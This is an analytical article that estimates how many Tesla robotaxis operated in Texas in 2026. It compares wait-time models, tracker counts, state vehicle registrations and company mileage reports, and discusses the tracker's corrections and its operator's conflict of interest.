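A car finishing another ride can make this estimate too high. In McKanna's example, a car has a six-minute ETA because it needs four minutes to drop off its passenger and two more to reach the next one. If all 12 points had six-minute ETAs of this kind, the formula would give two idle cars when there were none. Padding the ETAs makes the estimate too low. Adding five minutes to every ETA in the first scenario reduces the estimate from four cars to one.

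### How many free cars does a short wait require?

Research on ride-hailing offers a simpler way to check these numbers. *Optimizing Pricing, Repositioning, En-Route Time, and Idle Time in Ride-Hailing Systems* (2021) credits Arnott (1996) with showing that the average pick-up distance is proportional to the inverse square root of the density of idle cars. Halving the wait therefore takes four times as many free cars. *Repositioning, Ride-matching, and Abandonment in On-demand Ride-hailing Platforms* (2025) gives the formula for the average pick-up time:

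average wait = 1/(2v√ρ),

where v is the speed and ρ is the number of free cars per square mile. It assumes that free cars are randomly spread and that the nearest one takes the ride.

At the speed used in the five-point example, the average wait in Austin's 244-square-mile zone would be 13 minutes with four free cars and six and a half minutes with sixteen.

This exposes a weakness in the tracker's formula for idle cars, which doesn't account for the size of the service area. In the site's first scenario, the average wait is five minutes and the formula gives four idle cars. The square-root law gives the same answer for an area of 36 square miles. If the 12 points were spread over the whole Austin zone, the same wait would require about 27 idle cars. That figure isn't reliable either, because Tesla could have kept waits short with fewer cars by keeping them near the places where people usually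 order them. But the tracker's figure of four could be several times too low.

Waymo's service in Austin shows that waiting times are weak evidence of total fleet size. The Star-Telegram, citing the Austin American-Statesman, reported an average wait of about three to six minutes outside peak periods. Waits that short require only about 7 to 28 free cars across the 90-square-mile service area that Electrek reported in February. Waymo had more than 250 vehicles in the city by May, according to Reuters, so most of them could have been busy, charging or parked without making the wait any longer.

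### The evidence from Austin

In December 2025 McKanna had found 32 plates in Austin but believed, though he called this speculative, that Tesla was using fewer than ten cars at once. He based this on the erratic waiting times, on repeatedly getting the same car, and on an estimate from someone who had watched the depot that one to five cars were out at a time. Over the previous week, the tracker had found the service unavailable about 60% of the time.

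The guess didn't come from the tracker's formula for active cars. In *Weekly Data Update*, McKanna (2025) first announced an estimate based on waiting times on 26 December, four days after he spoke to Electrek. Electrek's article gave the number as about five cars in one place and three to six in another.

Tesla's mileage suggests the lowest of these numbers were too low. The company reported 250,000 paid miles by 22 October 2025 and 650,000 by 28 January 2026, an increase of about 4,100 miles a day. If all those miles were driven in Austin, as the tracker assumes, and the cars averaged 20 to 30 miles an hour, about six to nine cars were driving paid miles at any moment, averaged over day and night. That fits McKanna's "fewer than 10" but is hard to reconcile with the one to five that the person at the depot suggested.

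It also weakens Electrek's argument that "high service demand" really meant little or no supply. In many cases, the cars were probably on the road but already taken. Either way, Tesla had too few cars out to meet demand.

Availability gives another rough estimate. In the model used by *To Own or Not to Own?* (2026), a passenger gets a ride if at least one idle car is close enough. If x is the average number of free cars within reach, the chance of getting a ride is

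1 − e^(−x).

The table applies this to three sets of checks in Austin.

| Date | Source of the checks | A car was available | Average number of free cars within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Robotaxi Tracker, one week | about 40% of the time | 0.5 |
| February 2026 | Robotaxi Tracker, 48 hours | 19% of the time | 0.2 |
| April 2026 | Reuters, three weeks | 73% of checks | 1.3 |

The service was probably easier to use in April than in December, but the difference may be smaller than it looks. Austin switched to 24-hour service on 11 December, so the tracker's December figure includes nights, while the Reuters reporter checked only from morning through evening. The February figure covers only two days, and rain could have closed the service for part of them. Robotaxi Tracker's *Weekly Wait-Time Data Update (Apr 10, 2026)* (2026) appears in a list of weekly summaries in which Austin's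 results improve sharply in some weeks and worsen in others.

The Reuters checks are the best evidence for spring 2026 because they don't depend on McKanna's site. A reporter looked up the wait eight times a day for three weeks, about 170 times in all. According to The Star, the wait was over 15 minutes about half the time and at least 25 minutes on more than a quarter of checks. On 27% of checks, no car was available.

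The half of checks with waits over 15 minutes may or may not include the checks that found no car, so the reporter could have got a car within 15 minutes on between 23% and 50% of checks. At the speed assumed earlier, such a car would be within 4.5 miles, and a circle of that radius covers about a quarter of the Austin zone. This implies an average of between one and three free cars in the whole zone.

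Austin officials put Tesla's fleet in the city at about 50 vehicles around that time, so very few were free at any moment. The waiting times don't show what the others were doing. The estimate also assumes that free cars were randomly spread across the city. The true number of free cars could be even lower if the reporter always checked from a district where Tesla kept its cars, and it would be higher if the ETAs were padded.

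Only scattered reports cover late May. A Bloomberg reporter who tested the service in the weeks before 11 June often found long waits, of up to 30 minutes, and periods when the app refused bookings because of "high service demand", according to Insurance Journal. The service was clearly still short of free cars, but these reports are too few to show whether it had improved or worsened since April.

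### Why 20 cars in a week can mean five at once

The tracker's count of 20 unsupervised cars in late May covers a whole week, so a car that worked only on Monday and another that worked only on Thursday both count, even though they were never on the road together. The average number out at once is

cars used in the week × the share of the week that each spends on the road.

If each of the 20 cars worked 40 hours in the week, an average of 20 × 40/168, or fewer than five, would be on the road at once. About three of those would be in Austin, and the other two cities would each average fewer than one.

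Tesla didn't publish its cars' working hours, so the table shows a range. The last column uses the earlier estimate of 34 cars for a steady fleet.

| Hours on the road per car per day | Average out at once, 20 cars | Average out at once, 34 cars |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 11 |
| 12 | 10 | 17 |
| 20 | 17 | 28 |

A robotaxi can't work around the clock because Tesla has to charge, clean and inspect it. Tesla was still using its existing charging stations and service centres for this in the spring, according to Musk. Tesla may also have sent out fewer cars at night, when fewer people want rides, so the number on the road in the afternoon could be well above the daily average.

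McKanna's December figures suggest that fewer than a third of the known cars were on the road at once. At that rate, about six of 20 cars would be out at any one time. But his count of 32 plates was cumulative, so the cars still in service may have been on the road for longer hours than this rate implies.

The difference between the number of cars seen in a week and the number on the road at any moment matters most in Dallas and Houston, where the tracker recorded three cars each in the week to 26 May. If each car is on the road half the time, independently of the others, a city has no cars on the road for an eighth of the time and only one for another three-eighths. When there is only one, a single passenger can make the service unavailable to everyone else.

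Reuters reporters had this kind of trouble in both cities before 12 May. In Dallas, a reporter searched for 36 minutes before the app offered a car, which was another 19 minutes away. In Houston, a reporter completed one ride and tried to book a second. The app offered her the same car, 13 minutes away, and later cancelled the ride. She found no other car in the next half hour and took an Uber.

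## How well did the May counts hold up against official records and later corrections?

The May counts for Texas held up fairly well. On 28 May 2026 Tesla had 42 vehicles registered in the state, and Robotaxi Tracker had recorded 40 active Teslas over thirty days. Its seven-day counts were much further from the official figure. By August the site was missing most of Tesla's unsupervised cars, but the official figure limits how large the same error could have been in May.

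### What does the Texas register list?

New Texas rules for commercial operators of automated vehicles took effect on 28 May. Until then, Bloomberg reported, the state required only that the vehicles have cameras and insurance and be able to follow traffic laws. Operators must now tell the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) how many vehicles they run, and the department publishes the list online. They must also provide guidance for first responders.

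Operators certify their own technology. Tesla certified its Model Y robotaxis as "Level 4", meaning the system does all the driving within set limits and can stop safely without human help, according to Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running*, apparently from mid-June. Tesla also keeps its own list of vehicles, as Hale notes in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026). The register therefore depends on Tesla, though not on the people who report cars to Robotaxi Tracker.

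Each entry in the register gives the car's model year, make, model and vehicle identification number (VIN), which is the manufacturer's serial number for the car. Platform Aeronaut's tracker, a separate website built on the register, copies these details and compares successive versions of the list. Platform Aeronaut warns that the date the tracker first finds a VIN isn't necessarily the date the car went into service.

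The register doesn't show which city a car works in, whether it carries passengers or whether an employee is on board. Press accounts of the first list often went beyond what it showed. Bloomberg described the 42 vehicles as "operating as robotaxis", and Dnistran wrote that they were offering rides. Most probably were, but a car could be on the list while parked in a depot.

The list also left out some Teslas that were already in Texas. In mid-May CleanTechnica had found 38 Cybercabs in the tracker's Austin test fleet, but Tesla didn't register any until around 1 September, according to 车圈内参's *特斯拉将Cybercab纳入Robotaxi运营体系，登记45辆* (2026). Presumably Tesla didn't have to list cars it was only testing, so the 42 listed cars are those it intended for its commercial service, not all its automated cars in the state.

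### Is the match with 42 a coincidence?

The table compares the 42 registered vehicles with the tracker's late May counts for Texas.

| Tracker count for Texas | Cars | Share of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 7-day active, unsupervised | 20 | 48% |
| 7-day active, all cars | 25 | 60% |
| 30-day active, unsupervised | 33 | 79% |
| 30-day active, all cars | 40 | 95% |
| Cumulative, unsupervised | 38 or 39 | 90% or 93% |

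The cumulative count was almost as close to the official figure as the thirty-day count of 40, and Dnistran still found it at 39 on 29 May.

A large hidden fleet in Texas is therefore very unlikely. Tesla would have had to leave most of it off an official list on the day the rules took effect, and the tracker's contributors would have had to miss nearly all the same cars.

The match doesn't prove that the two lists contain the same cars. If 30 cars were on both lists, 12 were registered but unseen, and 10 were seen but unregistered, the totals would still be 42 and 40. Some mismatch like this is likely, because the thirty-day count includes cars that Tesla withdrew earlier in May and leaves out working cars that nobody reported.

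It is also unclear whether Tesla registered the cars that still had a safety monitor. If it listed every robotaxi in Texas, the count of 40 is the right comparison. If it listed only the cars it planned to run without a monitor, the better comparison is the 33 unsupervised cars seen in thirty days or the 39 ever verified. The earlier estimate of 34 for a steady unsupervised fleet, plus the seven supervised cars seen in thirty days, gives 41. Several of these numbers are close to 42, so the official figure gives little reason to prefer one of them.

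Matching each VIN to a number plate would settle this. Trackers had matched many of Tesla's cars by September, but no outlet seems to have published matches for the first 42.

The seven-day count fits worst. Even if all 25 cars it recorded were on the list, it missed 17 of the 42 listed cars. The missed cars may have been parked, waiting to enter service, or carrying passengers who didn't log their rides.

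The choice of count also affects the comparison with Waymo, which had 577 registered vehicles in Texas, nearly 14 times as many as Tesla. Using the tracker's 25 active Teslas instead raises the ratio to 23, but this compares all of Waymo's registered vehicles with only the Teslas seen in one week. Avride, another self-driving company, had 317 registered vehicles, according to Electrek.

### Seventeen more cars in twelve days

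By 9 June Tesla had 59 registered vehicles and Waymo had more than 600, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla's registered total had grown by 40% in twelve days, but the tracker's seven-day count of Teslas in Texas was 26 in Electrek's mid-June article, only one more than on 26 May. Sixteen were in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston.

Tesla may have registered the 17 cars before using them, or passengers may have been riding in them without logging the trips. Some may also have been cars the trackers already knew, from which Tesla was removing the safety monitors. In early June Ashok Elluswamy announced that riders could hail driverless cars across the whole Austin service area instead of only part of it. If the first list excluded supervised cars, Tesla would have had to add each of those cars to it before removing the monitor.

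Electrek treated the difference between registered and recorded cars as unused permits. It compared 14 unsupervised cars with 42 registrations and wrote that Tesla was using less than a third of them "at any given time". By 9 June the register already listed 59 cars, so the share was closer to a quarter. But a seven-day count doesn't show how many cars were in use at any given time.

### The August correction

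In mid-August Robotaxi Tracker showed 28 active unsupervised Teslas in six markets across Texas and Florida. About a week later, McKanna had identified 54 in Austin alone, The Next Web reported. He found them in records of 170 rides over two weeks and counted roughly 30 more unsupervised cars in Dallas and Houston over the previous week.

McKanna explained that some of the site's measures had been lagging and that he had changed their data sources. Some cars also had outdated "supervised" labels. A lag can leave a working car out of every active count, but a wrong label doesn't change the total.

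Ro (2026) reports in *Unsupervised Tesla Robotaxis numbers in Texas spike ahead of the Cybercab launch* that the site showed more than 150 unsupervised Teslas in Texas on 23 August. Ro doesn't give the period covered, so the figure may include cars seen weeks earlier. Ro concludes from McKanna's explanation that Tesla might have had more cars than the twenty-odd the site showed all summer.

Some of the increase was real. Tesla's registered fleet grew from 59 vehicles on 9 June to about 190 in late August. The August figure is the 476 vehicles registered on 22 September minus the 285 added in the previous thirty days, both reported in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles* (Lambert, 2026). Riders posting on Reddit and X also described Austin rides without monitors.

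Crash reports to the federal road-safety regulator also suggest real growth. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) counted three crashes a month involving driverless Teslas from May to July and nine in August. If the risk per mile stayed the same, the cars drove about three times as far in August as in each earlier month. These numbers are small, though, and the risk may have changed as Tesla used more cars without monitors.

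Contributors had also become more active. The 170 rides average 85 a week, compared with about 27 unsupervised rides a week in the ninety-day period that included May, so the site would have recorded more cars in August even if the fleet had stayed the same size.

The Next Web's article also repeated a report that Tesla's Austin fleet had shrunk from about 25 cars in the spring to around 17. If those figures came from the tracker, the correction had already superseded them.

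### How many cars does Tesla's mileage require?

Tesla's mileage helps separate real growth from better detection because it doesn't depend on passengers reporting cars. On 22 July the company told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles, as Compton reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (2026). On 3 September it announced that the total had passed one million, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. That is about 620,000 miles in 43 days, or

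620,000/43 ≈ 14,400 miles a day.

Converting this into a number of cars requires an assumption about how far each one drives. One benchmark is Waymo's fleet, which averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). That is 186 miles per car per day using Electrek's figure of 3,000 robotaxis, or 147 using the 3,791 vehicles in Waymo's recall.

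If each car drove 147 to 186 miles a day, Tesla needed 77 to 98 unsupervised cars to cover 14,400 miles a day. It needed more if its cars drove less than Waymo's. The table shows what the tracker's August figures would imply.

| Unsupervised cars | Source of the figure | Miles per car per day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | The tracker before the correction, six markets | 514 |
| 84 | McKanna's later counts for Austin, Dallas and Houston | 171 |
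| 150 | The tracker on 23 August, Texas | 96 |

The uncorrected count of 28 cars is not credible. At an average of 24 miles an hour, each car would have had to drive more than 21 hours a day, leaving under three hours for charging, cleaning and waiting. With 84 cars, the daily mileage per car is close to Waymo's. On this evidence, the site had been showing only about a third of the unsupervised cars in service.

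The mileage also confirms that the service grew. Tesla averaged about 2,100 unsupervised miles a day between the first unsupervised rides on 22 January and the announcement of 22 July, and almost seven times as many over the next six weeks.

This calculation is weakened by uncertainty about the dates, because Tesla gave the 380,000 miles when it announced its second-quarter results and the figure may have covered only the period to 30 June. In that case, the later average falls to about 9,500 miles a day, which would take 51 to 65 cars at Waymo's pace, still about twice what the tracker showed. Tesla gave no breakdown by city, as James noted in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026), so the calculation doesn't test the Austin count separately.

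### Did the May counts have the same fault?

Outdated labels could have caused only a small error in May. Even if every "supervised" label in Texas were wrong, the seven-day unsupervised count would rise from 20 to 25, and the thirty-day count from 33 to 40.

The late May labels also roughly matched the Bloomberg reporter's test rides in Austin, but the mid-June labels look less reliable. By Electrek's figures, Texas had 12 supervised cars at that time. If all 12 were in Austin, three-quarters of the city's 16 active cars had a monitor, even though Tesla had just extended driverless rides to the whole service area. The labelling problem may therefore have started in June.

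The effect of lagging data is harder to judge because McKanna didn't say in his published explanation when the lag began. On 27 May, his site reported that Tesla was blocking the collection of waiting times. The car counts were based on logged rides instead, but he may have had problems with both kinds of data.

A lag could have hidden some working cars in late May, but it is unlikely to have hidden two-thirds of them, the share it hid in August. If the 20 unsupervised cars in the seven-day count had been only a third of the fleet, Tesla would have had about 60, but it had registered 42 vehicles in the whole state.

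The mileage gives a second limit, and one that doesn't depend on the register. Suppose Tesla's daily unsupervised mileage didn't fall between 26 May and 22 July. Even if Tesla had driven all 380,000 miles in those 57 days, the late May figure could not have been above

380,000/57 ≈ 6,700 miles a day.

At 147 miles per car per day, this mileage is enough for at most about 45 cars, or about 74 if the total ran only to 30 June. A fleet of 200 unsupervised cars would fit only if each averaged at most 33 miles a day on the first calculation, or 54 on the second.

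The actual mileage in late May was probably well below the limit, because Tesla had been driving without monitors since January. If the total had grown throughout at the July and August rate of about 17% a week, Tesla would have been covering about 2,400 unsupervised miles a day in late May. That would average 120 miles a day per car with 20 cars, or 70 with 34. Both averages are reasonable for a new service, so the mileage doesn't show whether the seven-day count or the larger estimate was more accurate.

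Another of Tesla's figures casts doubt on the count of 34 active cars across all locations. BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* put total paid miles at 2.4 million by the end of the second quarter, about 41% more than at the end of the first. Tesla therefore added roughly 700,000 paid miles in 91 days, or about 7,700 a day. With 34 cars, each would have had to average 226 paid miles a day, well above Waymo's daily average per car for all driverless miles. With the 92 cars in the thirty-day count, each would have had to average 84 paid miles a day.

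This is weaker evidence for late May, because the figure is an average for the quarter and the fleet was larger in April. BASENOR's total may also exclude the Bay Area. If so, it should be compared with the Texas counts, and the seven-day figure fits even worse, because each of the 25 cars would have had to average more than 300 paid miles a day.

### McKanna's internship at Tesla

McKanna, who ran the main outside count, revised it sharply upwards the same summer he interned with Tesla's Robotaxi team. The Next Web reported the internship, citing The Verge.

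This is a conflict of interest, and it makes the site's figures from that summer less independent than those of the previous winter. The correction may still be right, since passengers separately described unsupervised rides in Austin, and 28 cars could not have driven the miles that Tesla reported. The mileage also came from Tesla, but the increase in crash reports is at least some evidence that the extra driving took place. None of the reports suggests that McKanna used internal company data for the site.

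The internship is a poor reason to distrust the May counts, even if McKanna already had the offer by then, as he may have, since companies often recruit summer interns months ahead. A bias in Tesla's favour would have made the counts too high, but all of them were below the official figure. They were also embarrassing for Tesla, whose critics quoted them widely.

### Eight cars in September

On 22 September Lambert reported that eight Teslas had been seen carrying passengers in Austin in the previous seven days. Earlier in the month the same count had risen above 100, after staying between 20 and 40 for most of the year. He concluded that the fleet had "crashed" back to roughly its size at the June 2025 launch.

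Tesla had 476 registered vehicles at the time, 409 Model Ys and 67 Cybercabs. Trackers had matched 265 of them to number plates seen on the road, and people had seen 179 in the previous thirty days. Lambert doesn't explain how the matching worked. An unmatched car may have been idle, or perhaps nobody had connected its VIN with its plate.

| Measure | Late May | 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in Texas | 42 | 476 |
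| Recorded in thirty days | 40 in Texas | 179 of the registered cars |
| Recorded in seven days, Austin | 19, if all supervised cars were there | 8, carrying passengers |

Lambert compared eight cars in Austin with all 476 registrations, which cover the whole state. The thirty-day figures make a fairer comparison. The tracker's count was 95% of the registered total in May and 38% in September. Many of the cars registered in September were new and may not have entered service. A larger fleet also needs more reports, so contributors who could keep up with 40 cars would miss many more out of several hundred.

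More people than usual were taking rides at the time of the September peak. Tesla held a Cybercab launch event in Austin on 3 September and invited supporters and influencers, who filmed their trips. Lambert himself noted that the videos dried up after these guests left the city.

A change in reporting could have caused the whole swing, even if Tesla withdrew no cars. Suppose Austin had a steady fleet of 150 cars and reports were randomly distributed among them. About 165 reports in a week would produce a count of 100 cars, while eight or nine reports would produce a count of eight.

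Tesla's mileage supports this explanation. Motorhead put the driverless total at nearly two million miles through September, so Tesla drove close to a million in the 27 days after the event, or about 35,000 a day. Even if only half of those miles were in Austin, eight cars would each have had to drive about 2,200 miles a day, averaging more than 90 miles an hour around the clock. Tesla may have driven less in the week Lambert described, but the count of eight must have missed most of the Austin fleet.

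The May counts depended on contributors in the same way, though they probably swung less. In the earlier model, 34 unsupervised cars averaging 0.9 reports each per week would produce about 31 reports a week. Losing ten of those would have cut the expected seven-day count from 20 cars to about 15.

### From company mileage to more than 1,000 Cybercabs

By October, Robotaxi Tracker had a mileage page based on Tesla's new weekly safety report and Waymo's quarterly data rather than on sightings. Tesla reported 438,000 miles without a monitor in Austin in the week to 18 October, 30% more than the week before, according to Lambert's article on the mileage figures. At Waymo's mileage per car, that would take about 340 to 430 cars in Austin alone.

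Musk cited the Austin figure as a victory over Waymo, which averaged about 406,000 miles a week there from April to June. But Tesla's figure was for its best week so far. Across all markets, Tesla's best week was 558,000 miles, about a seventh of Waymo's weekly average for those months.

On 2 December Tesla announced that it had reached 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it wasn't clear whether this total included supervised driving or testing. If all 10 million miles were unsupervised, Tesla must have averaged nearly 900,000 a week since the end of September. That is possible given how quickly the service was growing, but the announcement isn't precise enough to produce another estimate of the fleet's size.

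The number of registered vehicles grew even faster than the mileage in the autumn. IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026) reported that Tesla added 201 vehicles on 17 November, 200 of them Cybercabs, and retook the lead from Waymo for the most registered vehicles in Texas. Tesla had first passed Waymo a week earlier, but Waymo briefly regained the lead.

| Date in 2026 | Tesla vehicles registered in Texas | Cybercabs among them | Waymo vehicles | Source |
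|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 0 | 577 | Bloomberg |
| 9 June | 59 | 0 | More than 600 | Insurance Journal |
| Late August | About 190 (inferred) | Not reported | Not reported | Lambert |
| 1 September | About 314 | 45 | Not reported | 车圈内参 |
| 22 September | 476 | 67 | Not reported | Lambert |
| 17 November | 1,507 | 773 | 1,321 | IT之家 |
| 26 November | Not reported | 1,107 | Not reported | Hale |

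Tesla registered another 285 Cybercabs on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day, the most in a single day, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026). If the number of Model Ys hadn't changed since 17 November, Tesla then had about 1,840 registered vehicles in Texas, 44 times as many as on 28 May.

Hale reported that riders had logged 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs, or 47%. That figure understates the tracker's coverage, because riders had had little chance to use the 285 cars Tesla had just added. Riders had logged about 63% of the 822 Cybercabs registered before that day.

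Some of the remaining cars were probably waiting for Cybercab service to start. In mid-November passengers could ride in Cybercabs only in Austin, but a video showed more than 50 parked in Dallas, where Tesla was preparing to introduce them. By 2 December Cybercabs were carrying passengers in both cities.
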